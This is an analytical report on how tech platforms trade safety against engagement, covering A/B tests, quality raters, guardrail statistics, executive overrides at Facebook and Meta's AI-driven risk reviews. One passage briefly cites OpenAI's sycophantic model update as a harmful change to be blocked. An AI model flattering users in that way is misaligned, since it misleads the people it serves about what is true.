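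One platform at the workshop advised that "a narrow scope works". A platform can, for example, reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but making teenagers happier in general is hard. Similarly, an internal Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. If this study measured the same change as the tests in the school districts' brief, the 2% gives some idea of the benefit that Zuckerberg weighed against a 1% loss of advertising revenue.

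### Survey answers as a ranking signal

Platforms also ask users about individual posts, train a model to predict the answers, and use the predictions to rank the feed. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. The predictions are weak for any one post. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, which means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in those answers. They can still improve a feed on average because ranking applies them to a huge number of posts.

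Non-engagement signals are information about a post other than whether people are likely to click, comment or keep watching. In 2020, Facebook ran a 15-day test that added one such signal, a prediction of whether users would say a political post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another Facebook experiment, a model that learned from acts such as dismissing a post reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%, and more users said that posts were worth their time.

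Survey wording affects the result. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That is a sensible way to find a useful signal, but the answers aren't independent proof that those measures were right.

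Cunningham and colleagues conclude that surveys about individual posts and better measures of quality are the most promising near-term approaches. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for this. The case for quality measures is stronger because platforms have published some experiments that followed users for months.

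### Google's quality ratings

Google asks people outside its product teams to judge proposed changes to Search. Sullivan (2020), in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, describes a typical task in which Google samples perhaps a few hundred searches and shows raters the current results and the results after the proposed change. The raters judge whether each page meets the searcher's need and how expert and trustworthy its source is. For a carrot cake recipe, they might check the author's cooking credentials. At the time, Google had more than 10,000 raters, who worked from guidelines more than 160 pages long.

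Google can use these ratings to reject a bad idea before it reaches any user, and to judge a proposal's quality without measuring clicks. It can then test promising changes in a live experiment on a small share of searches. Google says that engineers, search analysts, and legal and privacy experts review all the evidence and decide whether to launch.

The Integrity Institute has claimed that Google eliminates 190 potential features through quality assessments for every A/B test it runs on real people, but Google's figures don't support this. The table's 2016 figures come from Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*, the 2018 figures from Search Engine Roundtable's *We Made Over 3,200 Changes With 654,680 Experiments In Search Last Year*, the 2019 figures from Sullivan, and the 2022 figures from Olivier (2024), in *Google leak*.

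| Year | Search quality tests | Live experiments | Launches | Quality tests per live experiment | Quality tests per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 130,336 | 9,800 | 1,653 | 13 | 79 |
| 2018 | 595,429 | 15,096 | 3,234 | 39 | 184 |
| 2019 | 383,605 | About 17,000 | About 3,600 | 23 | 107 |
| 2022 | 894,660 | 13,280 | 4,725 | 67 | 189 |

Whoever made the claim probably used the 2022 figures and mistook launches for live experiments. Even the correct ratio, 67 quality tests per live experiment, doesn't mean that Google eliminated 66 features for each one it tested live, because one feature can go through many quality tests. Google runs far more tests with raters than with users, but the figures don't show how many ideas the raters stopped.

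Ratings can miss rare harms, just as live tests can. If one search in 1,000 returns dangerous advice, a random sample of 300 searches has a 74% chance of containing none of them. A company can instead choose searches where bad results would do the most damage, such as questions about overdoses, but it has to know in advance which searches those are.

Another problem arises when engineers optimise the product for the ratings. Google uses ratings to train its algorithms, according to Olivier, so they can affect rankings indirectly, though Sullivan writes that a rating doesn't directly affect how a page ranks. In the US antitrust case over Google Search, a witness for the plaintiffs argued that Google was "teaching to the test". In slides released by the US Department of Justice (2023), the witness said this made Google's quality lead over Bing look larger than it was. A company can reduce the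 problem by keeping some rated searches away from the teams that train its ranking models.

A social network could have raters compare stored feeds from before and after a change. This would work best for public posts. Raters are less able to judge whether a private message is unwelcome, and reading it would create a privacy problem.

### How Google measured what users learn about ads

A short test can produce a wrong estimate of a change's value because users are still adjusting to the change. Search ads are a well-documented example. If Google shows more ads, it gets more clicks at first, but people who keep seeing bad ads learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this "ads blindness" and the opposite response to good ads "sightedness".

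*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running an A/B test for longer isn't enough to measure users' learning. The direct effect of showing more ads can change from month to month because of the season or other updates to the system. These changes can be larger than the effect of learning, and the team found it basically impossible to remove them with a statistical model.

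The researchers instead gave both groups the same ads after a long A/B test and kept comparing them. Any remaining difference then came from what users had learned during the test. They made a similar comparison before the test to check that the groups had started out alike.

Suppose control users see two ads per page and click each one 5% of the time, which gives 0.10 clicks per page. Treatment users see three ads and click each one 4% of the time, which gives 0.12 clicks per page, a gain of 20%. After several months, both groups get two ads. Control users still click each ad 5% of the time, but treatment users click only 3.75% of the time. They have become a quarter less likely to click, so the long-run effect of the third ad is 1.2 × 0.75 − 1 = −0.10, a 10% loss in clicks per page.

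This method produces no result until the test ends, so the team added another experiment. Each day, the team showed the new version to a fresh random set of browsers that had nearly always had the old version, and compared them with browsers that had been getting the new version for weeks. Both sets saw the same ads that day and differed only in their history, so Google could track users' learning as it happened. In ten experiments with different numbers of ads and different ranking methods, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

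In the example, if the learned effect approaches its final level with a time constant of 30 days, only about a fifth of it appears in the first week. At that point, the extra ad would still seem to raise clicks by about 14%. It would start to reduce clicks after about 33 days, long after a typical A/B test has ended.

Each of these studies usually took about three months, which is too slow for everyday launches, so the team built models to predict the long-term response from short-term measures. The important measures were ad relevance and the quality of the pages the ads led to (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015, *Focus on the Long-Term*). Google included the predictions in its overall evaluation criterion, so a change that immediately increased clicks could score lower because of how users would learn to respond to ads over time.

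This affected what Google launched. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and reported benefits for both users and the business.

The experiments tracked users by browser cookies, so people who often deleted them would have dropped out. Hohnhold and colleagues thought it unlikely that this explained the results, because ad quality reliably predicted the size of the effect. The models worked less well for changes to the page's design. They also covered only users' responses, though advertisers might have changed their behaviour too.

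Fewer ads don't necessarily make users value a service more. For years, Facebook showed no ads in the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 53,083 people, these users valued Facebook no more than others did. Either the ads bothered people very little, or benefits such as discovering products made up for the annoyance. The results don't conflict with Google's, because Google's studies measured willingness to click on ads and Facebook's measured the value of the whole service.

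### Facebook's year of fewer notifications

Facebook's notification team faced a similar choice. Sending people only a few of the most relevant notifications made them more satisfied, but they visited Facebook less. Staff suspected that more satisfied people would eventually use the service more, so they kept the experiment running for a year.

The lost visits gradually came back, and by the end of the year people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the control group, according to Meta's account (*Analytics at Meta*, 2023), as quoted on a personal blog. Meta's staff attributed this to people opening Facebook more often of their own accord once they were interrupted less. The quoted account doesn't give the size of the loss or the gain, so it's unclear whether the later gain had made up for the earlier loss by the time the test ended.

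Instagram later tried to avoid the initial loss. Meta (2022) described a model that estimated whether a notification would cause a visit, so Instagram could drop notifications to people who were about to open the app anyway. It sent substantially fewer notifications and found no decline in engagement.

Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that another Instagram system lowered the scores of notifications that resembled recent ones. This significantly cut the daily number of notifications and raised the share that people clicked. A higher click rate is weaker evidence than visits, because it rises automatically when a company drops notifications that people rarely click. If users click 20 of 100 notifications and the company removes 50 that received only 2 of those clicks, the click rate rises from 20% to 36%, while total clicks fall by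 10%.

The year-long test is relevant to Snapchat's quiet hours, which Snap removed after an A/B test showed a gain in daily users without them. A longer test might have found that the gain disappeared as people grew tired of notifications at night. But nobody has reported such a test, and the gain might have lasted, since teenagers woken at night may keep opening the app for years.

### Which safety changes a longer test can rescue

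Several platforms have reported an early result and a later one for the same kind of change:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms from ranking | About 0.4% more posts shown after one month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
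| YouTube adds watch time to clicks as its goal | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Fewer visits | More visits after a year |
| Facebook uses a nearly chronological feed | Time spent down 3% after 10 days | Time spent down 20% on average over three months, in a separate experiment |

The first four rows support the view that higher quality benefits a platform in the long run. The last row shows that a longer test does not always help. Several platforms have kept users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users continued to spend less time and return less often. If a company wanted such a feed for safety reasons, a longer test would only give clearer evidence of the lost engagement.

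A safety change that fails a short test can pass a longer one if people gradually notice that the product has improved and use it more. For example, clickbait wastes readers' time, so they can learn to trust a feed that contains less of it. The benefit then appears in retention metrics, such as monthly users or sessions, which measure whether people choose to come back.

Many safety changes don't work this way. A limit on mass messaging protects strangers from scammers, and the scammers it restricts will never come to like it. A break reminder might help people permanently cut their use of an app, in which case a longer test would show a lasting drop in sessions.

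Retention is also a poor measure of rare harms. Suppose a change protects one user in 10,000 from extortion, and each of those users would otherwise have quit. Retention would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. If half of all users normally return, detecting that gain would take about 400 million users per group.

Long tests are more useful when they also measure harm. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, published in March 2025, recommends that platforms continuously run holdouts of 12 months or more, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. It also recommends that platforms disclose how they measure long-term value to users and how they judge their product teams, and that they publish measurements of harm to at-risk groups. Without these disclosures, a company could satisfy the proposal with a year-long test showing that its changes had increased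 time spent.

Large platforms already have the testing systems needed to measure harm or long-term value. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used a Facebook holdout group that suited its question and that, according to Collis, the researchers "stumbled upon." Publishing results from such groups would cost far less than building a new testing system, although companies may not want competitors or plaintiffs to read them.

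If the company withholds every change from a holdout group, the people in it also go without new protections for a year. The company could give everyone the protections against serious harm and withhold only other changes, but it could then no longer use the holdout to measure their effect. For a severe harm, a shorter test or a gradual introduction by region may be a better compromise.

In the more recent Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants used safer feeds for at least three months, so Stray and colleagues think the effects they found, including less time spent on Facebook and Reddit, would probably last. This suggests that some trade-offs are permanent and that a company can't resolve them by waiting.

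### A safety guardrail worked through

A company can also require teams to show that each ordinary feature doesn't increase harm. Suppose a social network is testing a new way to suggest friends, with 640,000 users in each group. The company is worried about extortion by strangers, which happens to 1 user in 10,000 during the test. It also tracks a more common proxy, receiving any message from a stranger, which happens to 20% of users.

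The company sets a margin of 1% for the proxy, so the share may rise from 20% to no more than 20.2%. The feature passes if the whole 95% interval for the change lies below this margin. If the feature really has no effect, its chance of passing is:

power = Φ(*m*/SE − 1.96)

Here *m* is the margin, SE is the standard error of the difference between the groups, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For the proxy, SE is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 640,000), or about 0.07 percentage points. The margin of 0.2 points is 2.83 standard errors, so the power is Φ(0.87), or 81%.

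The same calculation for extortion gives a very different result:

| Metric | Margin (relative rise) | Chance that a harmless feature passes the guardrail | Chance that a deterioration test detects a rise equal to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message from a stranger | 1% | 81% | 81% |
| Extortion | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Extortion | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Extortion | 50% | 81% | 72% |

With a 10% margin on extortion, the guardrail would block 92% of harmless features because the test is too small to show that they stay within the margin. A company that ran hundreds of tests a year would soon abandon the rule. It might switch to a deterioration test, but that test would miss a 10% rise in extortion 92% of the time. Even if extortion rose by 30%, from about 64 cases to 83, about two in three tests would show no significant increase.

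"No significant harm found" is therefore uninformative unless the company also states how much harm the test could have detected. In this case, a complete launch report would state that the test found no significant increase in extortion but could reliably detect only an increase of more than 50%. Reviewers would then know they needed other evidence.

The proxy provides such evidence only if it is closely linked to the harm. A new way of suggesting friends could reduce messages from strangers overall while introducing more teenagers to the few strangers who are dangerous. The company would need to check what usually came before the extortion in past cases, and might find a better proxy, such as a stranger contacting many teenagers at one school.

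Margins also add up across features, as could happen under Meta's limits for teenagers. If 50 features each increased messages from strangers by the full 1% allowed, those messages would rise by 64% in total. Keeping the total increase to about 5% would require a margin of 0.1% per feature, and each test would then need 64 million users per group.

A holdout can detect some harms that the separate tests miss. Suppose each of the 50 features raises extortion by 1%. Any one test has about a 3% chance of detecting this. After all 50 launches, a holdout of 640,000 users would have about 64 cases over the length of a normal test, while an equally large group with all the features would have about 105. The company would have about an 89% chance of detecting the difference. It wouldn't know which features to withdraw, but it would have good reason to stop and investigate.

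### Exchange rates between safety and engagement

A company can use better metrics to measure what it gains and loses, but it still has to choose an exchange rate, meaning the loss of engagement or revenue it will accept for a given reduction in harm. The weight *w* in the break-reminder example and β in the departing Facebook employee's note were both exchange rates.

Companies already use such rates for business goals. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes revenue and engagement as critical goals that often conflict. LinkedIn uses a "Revenue-Engagement Tradeoff" mechanism to decide how to mix ads with posts from members' contacts, and the researchers showed members different ads to see how their behaviour changed over time. None of the companies in the cases above has published a similar rate for safety.

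Without a stated rate, different teams can make inconsistent decisions. Suppose one proposal would reduce sessions by 0.1% and prevent 500 threats a month, while another would reduce sessions by 0.3% and prevent 400. If one manager rejects the first and another accepts the second, the company loses more sessions and prevents fewer threats than it could have. If both managers required at least 2,000 threats prevented for each 1% of sessions lost, they would accept the first proposal and reject the second.

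A company's past decisions can show roughly how much revenue it would give up to reduce harm. If hiding like counts really reduced negative comparison by 2% and cost 1% of advertising revenue, Meta's refusal to launch the change for everyone suggests that it valued a 1% reduction at less than 0.5% of that revenue. However, Zuckerberg may have doubted the estimate, and one decision isn't enough to tell whether a company places little value on safety or doubts the evidence.

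Some people object to weighing harm against engagement at all. For the gravest harms, such as the sexual exploitation of children, a company may prefer a limit that no gain in engagement can offset. But a guardrail with a margin also makes a trade-off, because it allows any worsening within the margin and rules out anything beyond it, however large the gain. A stated exchange rate between harm and engagement at least lets others see and dispute the judgement, which may also be why a company would rather not write one down.

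Who sets the rate matters as much as the rate itself, because each team is rewarded for one side of the tradeoff. Google long kept its search and advertising teams apart for this reason. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Team Launched Changes That Negatively Impacted Revenue Substantially* (2021), Google engineer Ryan Moulton wrote that "an aggressive firewall" separated the teams and that the search team had knowingly launched ranking changes that substantially reduced revenue.

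In an internal email released as a trial exhibit by the US Department of Justice (2023), a Google employee asked colleagues whether to reconsider a rollback, or whether there were quick changes "that we know will increase queries". The employee worried that staff would think they were acting "because the Ads team needs revenue". The email is a request, so it doesn't prove that the search team agreed or that results got worse.

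Google's former head of search had objected to using the number of queries as a launch metric. "The easy ways are almost all bad," he wrote of attempts to raise it, according to Digital Journal. The Bing bug, for example, raised queries by making results worse. Search Engine Roundtable's *How Google Measures Search Quality* reports, from an interview with Elizabeth Tucker of Google, that people search less in the long term when search works badly. Digital Journal reports that in June 2020 Google put its head of advertising in charge of search as well.

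## Who can overrule the metrics, and what happens when they do

Even a company that has set an exchange rate between safety and engagement will face launches that the rate doesn't fit, and someone then has to decide whether to follow the metrics. In an override, an authorised person or body launches a change that fails on the metrics or stops one that passes.

A company can overrule its metrics in two ways. It can launch a safety change that failed its A/B test, such as the strong version of P(Bad for the World), the Facebook demotion that reduced sessions. It can also block a harmful change that passed, as OpenAI promised to do after its sycophantic update. A company can easily have the power to block without the power to launch. For example, a privacy reviewer may be able to block any new feature but have no way to get a break reminder released.

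Overruling the metrics to launch a safety change is probably harder than overruling them to block a feature. Blocking a feature means the company misses a gain, but its metrics stay where they are. If an executive launches a safety change that lowers sessions, everyone who watches the metrics can see the loss, and teams with engagement targets have to make it up elsewhere.

How an override works depends on who decides, what evidence they need, how long it lasts and who can reverse it. Facebook has been vague about who decides. After a 2021 hearing, US senator Chris Coons asked who resolved conflicts between the company's main goals and its integrity metrics. In its written answers, Meta (2023) said its process aimed at "building the best app over the long term" and that safety was an important part of judging that, but it named no person or body. Meta also wrote that it wouldn't consider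 a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. That is a reason to stop some harmful changes, but it doesn't help a safety change that reduces both engagement and problematic content.

### Facebook's "Eat Your Veggies" review

Facebook's "Eat Your Veggies" process gave engineering managers and four departments a say over every significant integrity change to ranking. According to Horwitz and Seetharaman, Joel Kaplan's policy team or the communications department could end a project by disapproving of it. If the reviewers couldn't agree, they set out their differing views and took the dispute to Mark Zuckerberg. The article doesn't describe a standard of evidence for objections or a deadline for resolving them.

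The review's defenders gave different reasons for it. Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set it up, said people had reasonable concerns that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. She thought some engineers had gone too far in trying to fix Facebook after the 2016 election. Rosen wrote that the process vetted new products before release, in response to valid criticism that technology companies did too little to anticipate unintended uses. Kaplan said he was trying to "instill some discipline, rigor and responsibility into the process".

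These are good reasons to review a change that affects what billions of people read. But if the purpose was to catch unintended effects, changes meant to raise engagement needed the same scrutiny. Growth experiments had no working hate-speech guardrails until late 2019.

Negative reviews from the policy team stopped a system for classifying extremely partisan content, and the wider review process ended a plan to demote political clickbait more strongly than other clickbait. Facebook weakened other proposals, including Sparing Sharing and penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news.

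Each added approval, like each added guardrail, makes a launch less likely. If five reviewers must all approve a proposal, and each independently approves 90% of them, only 59% pass. Real reviewers tend to agree with each other, so more would pass in practice. A safety change had to go through these approvals as well as its A/B test. No department could launch a change that had lost engagement, so for safety teams the review mainly added another chance of rejection.

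Zuckerberg could overrule the departments, and he partly did so when he approved Sparing Sharing at a fifth of its proposed weight. According to people briefed on the meeting where he approved it, he also asked the team not to bring him something like that again. Staff who hear this have less reason to appeal the next veto.

Support from another senior executive wasn't enough. Chris Cox, then chief product officer, championed much of the work on polarisation, but people involved said he hadn't won most of his fights over it. In September 2018, managers told News Feed staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". After Cox left several months later, the remaining staff had no senior advocate.

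### The emergency measures of November 2020

Facebook spent months before the 2020 US election preparing "break glass" measures for a disputed result. Several days after the vote, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the election were spreading widely. They proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality," a secret score that Facebook gave each news publisher based on signs of the quality of its journalism, and that normally had little influence on the feed.

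Zuckerberg agreed to the increase. According to Roose and colleagues, employees saw a jump in the visibility of CNN, NPR and The New York Times, while posts from strongly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Roose and colleagues give no test result for the change and say its effect on time spent was unclear. Zuckerberg therefore acted without waiting for engagement data, an easier decision than launching a change already known to reduce engagement.

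An outside estimate suggests that the emergency measures worked, though it can't isolate the effect of the N.E.Q. change. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues write in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Facebook made 63 temporary changes to the feed around this time. Using data from Meta on more than a thousand news sources, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They warn that a surge in election misinformation may have made the fall look larger. Facebook ended the N.E.Q. change in December, so something else must explain why the share stayed low until March.

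The emergency measures also affect how to read the 2020 experiment in which a nearly chronological feed had a 70% higher share of untrustworthy content than Facebook's usual feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and the measures were active in the comparison group's feed for more than half of that time. If they cut the usual feed's share by 24% from 3 November, and users viewed the same amount each day, the chronological feed's share would have been only about 46% higher than the usual feed's without the measures. This correction is rough because Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy content differently from the researchers who ran the experiment.

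At a meeting the week after the election, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity division, told reporters, "There has never been a plan to make these permanent." In December Facebook confirmed that it had reversed the N.E.Q. change. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the change was meant to limit false claims about the election, according to Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*. Meta later told the Senate that it had gradually turned off some emergency measures as warning signs, such as spikes in reported content, returned to earlier levels, and that it could use the N.E.Q. measure again.

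Some employees claimed instead, in documents and interviews, that Facebook withdrew the safeguards to protect growth, according to Bagchi and colleagues, who cite Horwitz's book. Both accounts could be true, because a plan to end a measure doesn't explain why executives refused to extend it. No published test compares use of Facebook with and without the N.E.Q. change, so it isn't clear how much the change affected growth.

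A company can adopt a time-limited override quickly, before settling the argument over its long-term drawbacks. Executives may also agree to it more readily because they know it will end. But the N.E.Q. change lasted only about a month, which, judging by Facebook's holdout for quality terms, was too short to learn its long-term effect on engagement. Any drop in sessions during November 2020 might have been temporary.

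The condition for ending the override also didn't address the employees' question of whether people would be better off with more reliable news all year. Reports of bad content can return to normal simply because the emergency is over.

A measure tied to a fixed calendar can also end too early. Facebook had paused political advertising around the general election, then allowed it again in Georgia on 16 December, less than three weeks before two Senate runoffs there. The Markup's *In Georgia, Facebook's Changes Brought Back a Partisan News Feed* (2021) followed 58 paid participants in the state. Before the ads resumed, links in election posts came mostly from news outlets. Afterwards, just over a third of the most common domains belonged to partisan campaign sites that were buying ads.

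The panel was small, and more than a third of the panelists who sent enough data saw no election posts at all. Some increase was inevitable once campaigns could buy ads, and some of the ads encouraged people to vote early. A Facebook spokesman said people see more political content everywhere as an election approaches. Still, Georgia's voters were about to choose two senators, even though the general election was over. The case shows that a company should base an end date on the risk it is trying to reduce.

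Temporary measures can become permanent. In 2020 Facebook temporarily stopped recommending political groups to American users, and in early 2021 it announced that it would keep the policy and extend it worldwide. It also adapted its election dashboard, built to detect spikes in harmful content, for elections in other countries. A review at the end of the emergency could have led to either decision, but Meta's answers don't explain why it kept these measures and dropped the N.E.Q. change.

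Twitter reversed one of its election measures too. It had encouraged people to add a comment before retweeting, and sharing fell by 20%, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook, Twitter Reverse Changes Meant to Curb Vote Misinformation*. Twitter said it no longer needed the temporary change. Since the change was meant to slow viral posts, the fall in sharing was both a loss of engagement and a sign that the measure was working. To separate the two effects, Twitter would have had to measure how much of the lost sharing was misinformation.

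### Changes launched at a cost to use

The best-known case of a company accepting less use is Facebook's 2017 drop in time spent, which came before the 2018 ranking change that favoured interactions between friends and family. In its results for the end of 2017, Facebook said it had already made changes in the previous quarter to show fewer viral videos, and that its changes had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. Computerworld also reported that the drop came before the company changed its News Feed. In its answers to the Senate, Meta wrongly attributed the drop to the 2018 change.

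On the earnings call, Meta, then called Facebook, put the loss at roughly 5% of time spent. Together with the number of hours lost, this implies that people spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook. With 1.4 billion daily users, the average loss was about two minutes out of 43. A guardrail with the 0.5% margin from the break-reminder example would have blocked a change a tenth as large.

The drop in time spent on Facebook had little visible effect on the company's finances. Facebook's average price per ad rose by 43% that quarter, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. If a 5% fall in time spent had cut the number of ads shown by 5%, the price rise would still have raised revenue by about 36%. An analyst told Reuters that investors would probably welcome better engagement and ad targeting. But Meta told the Senate that it lost billions of dollars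 in market value, and daily users in the United States and Canada fell from 185 million to 184 million.

Zuckerberg announced the changes himself and said the business would be stronger in the long term. Facebook was also under public pressure after the 2016 election, so it's impossible to say whether his support, the expected business gain or the public pressure mattered most. The changes were only partly about safety. Fewer viral videos may have improved how people spent their time without doing much about harassment or extortion.

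YouTube's 2019 cut in borderline recommendations is often cited as a similar sacrifice, but the figures YouTube gave don't show how much total watch time it lost. That January, YouTube said it would recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake cures or claiming the earth is flat. In June it said watch time from these recommendations had fallen by more than 50%, and in December it raised the figure to 70%. These figures mainly measure how well the change worked. If such recommendations had produced 1% of all watch time, a 70% cut would reduce the total by at most 0.7%, and by less if people watched something else instead.

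An independent audit found a smaller lasting improvement. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, collected more than eight million recommendations over 15 months, starting from videos by over 1,000 news and information channels. A classifier estimated what share of the recommended videos promoted conspiracy theories. That share fell from a peak of almost 10% in late 2018 to a low of about 3% in mid-2019. But when the researchers gave more weight to recommendations from popular videos, the share rebounded after May 2019 and ended only 40% below where it was when YouTube announced the policy.

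The audit didn't measure watch time, and it missed personalised recommendations because its software wasn't logged in, so it can't directly disprove YouTube's figure. It also can't show whether the rebound came from changes to the ranking system or from video makers adapting. But a safety change launched despite unfavourable metrics may not have a lasting effect. At Facebook, later growth launches undid some of the integrity team's work on ranking without anyone formally reversing it.

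*YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found that after YouTube demoted certain conspiracy videos, people shared those videos less on Twitter and Reddit. On Reddit, though, they shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels overall, which may mean that attention moved to less obviously harmful videos from the same channels.

Faddoul and colleagues attribute YouTube's announcement to growing pressure from legislators and the public. The company may also have expected to lose little. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, denied that extreme content was more engaging, and YouTube's earlier demotion of "trashy" videos had eventually raised watch time. Outside pressure and an expected long-run gain are both plausible explanations, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

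Pressure is easier to see in a more recent case, Meta's $18 billion settlement, which relies on AI to tell which users are children (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*). Age checks can reduce use if some people refuse them or get more restricted accounts. The $18 billion covers the whole settlement, so it doesn't show how much use Meta expected to lose. Some digital rights groups also worry that data collected to determine someone's age could be leaked, hacked or misused. A safety change can therefore have drawbacks for users that neither an engagement metric nor a harm metric measures.

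### Meta's automated risk review

In 2025 Meta began to change who could stop a launch. Previously, risk assessors had to approve product updates before they went out to billions of users. Under the new process, as NPR describes it, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system. The system lists the project's risks and the requirements for addressing them, and the team confirms before launch that it has met them.

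At Meta, people can still review a project that involves new risks or whose team wants more feedback, but the product team decides whether to ask them. According to internal documents, the company would soon automate up to 90% of risk assessments. The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* also reported that privacy teams had lost some of their authority to delay launches and that product teams had gained the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable.

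The people who want to launch a product at Meta now have more power to decide whether it is safe enough. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy. He said some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta's *Privacy progress update*, by contrast, says that privacy is a core component of performance evaluation for engineering teams. Both statements could be true if evaluations include privacy but give more weight to launching products.

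Meta replied that it automates only low-risk decisions and that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. Protti argues that automated checks can find problems while engineers are still writing code, and can apply the same standards to every product. Both are advantages, because an engineer can fix a problem more easily before the product is finished, and a tired reviewer may miss a familiar problem that software would find every time.

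Meta says senior experts make the critical decisions about products that existing requirements don't cover, then turn those decisions into new requirements. This could spread either good judgement or mistakes across thousands of launches, so Meta needs a way to find and correct bad requirements.

Audits could catch mistakes in automated reviews if they are large enough. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If it automates 90% of those reviews, people handle 180 and the system handles 1,620. Suppose the system misses a serious risk in 1% of its cases, or about 16 a month, and auditors recheck a random 5%, or 81 cases. They would have only a 56% chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes that month. Meta could do better by auditing more of the decisions that affect children or private messages, if it can identify them reliably.

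Later job cuts left fewer people to do this work. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reports that Meta eliminated roles in its risk organisation in October 2025 because technology could handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the reported layoffs at more than 100. Fewer staff may be enough if routine reviews need less work, but the cuts make it more important to know how often the system is wrong.

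*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that AI isn't suited to assessing these risks. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated effort but still needed checks by people.

There is little evidence yet about the results. Protti writes that reviews have become faster and more accurate, but gives no error rates. NPR's sources feared that harmful products would get through, but the article doesn't identify one that did. In the related work of content moderation, Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees nevertheless described the results as a mess, especially in languages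 other than English.

We couldn't learn much about risk review from those figures anyway. Moderators can check an AI system's decision on a post against the written rules, but a risk reviewer has to predict how people might misuse a product that doesn't exist yet, and may not learn for years whether the prediction was right.

Automation could also help some safety changes. NPR lists new safety features among the updates the system would mostly approve, so a team that once waited weeks for reviewers might now launch sooner. But if the feature reduces sessions, the team still needs someone to accept that drop and let it launch.

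### Which features of an override have evidence behind them

Companies have given these powers to very different people:

| Process | Main power | Who uses it | Evidence considered | How long it lasts | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat Your Veggies | Stop or weaken a safety change | Several departments | Views on bias, fairness and side effects | No limit reported | Zuckerberg |
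| N.E.Q. change | Launch a safety change | Zuckerberg | Spread of false election claims | About a month | Facebook |
| Meta's earlier risk review | Stop a launch | Risk assessors | Assessment of possible harm | Until assessors approve | Not reported |
| Meta's automated risk review | Set conditions for a launch | AI system, with the product team confirming | Questionnaire answers | Until the team confirms it has met the requirements | Human reviewers in some cases |
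| Airbnb's escalation | Stop a change or let it continue | Affected teams and other stakeholders | Failed guardrail and further analysis | Until the review ends | Not reported |
| OpenAI's promise | Stop a launch | Not stated | Testers' judgement and indirect measures | Not stated | Not stated |

The best-supported feature is a decision-maker with authority over both the safety team and the teams the change would hurt. At Facebook, Zuckerberg approved the N.E.Q. change and a weakened Sparing Sharing, and publicly defended the loss of 50 million hours. Cox was senior but lost most of his disputes. This evidence all comes from one company with an unusually powerful founder. Relying on one person also carries a risk. Zuckerberg was unconvinced by the case for hiding like counts, and Meta shelved that change.

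Some evidence supports preparing measures in advance. Facebook had spent months on its break-glass plans, and it raised the N.E.Q. weight within days of the vote. Without that work, engineers would have had to design the change during the emergency, with no time to look for side effects. But no comparable company faced the same election without a plan, so the benefit is hard to measure.

A time limit may have made the N.E.Q. change easier to approve, but it also gave Facebook a simple reason to end the change. The policy on political groups also started as a temporary measure, but it stayed in place. A company could reduce the risk of losing a useful measure by requiring a new decision before it expires, based on what the measure did, though none of these cases tests that approach.

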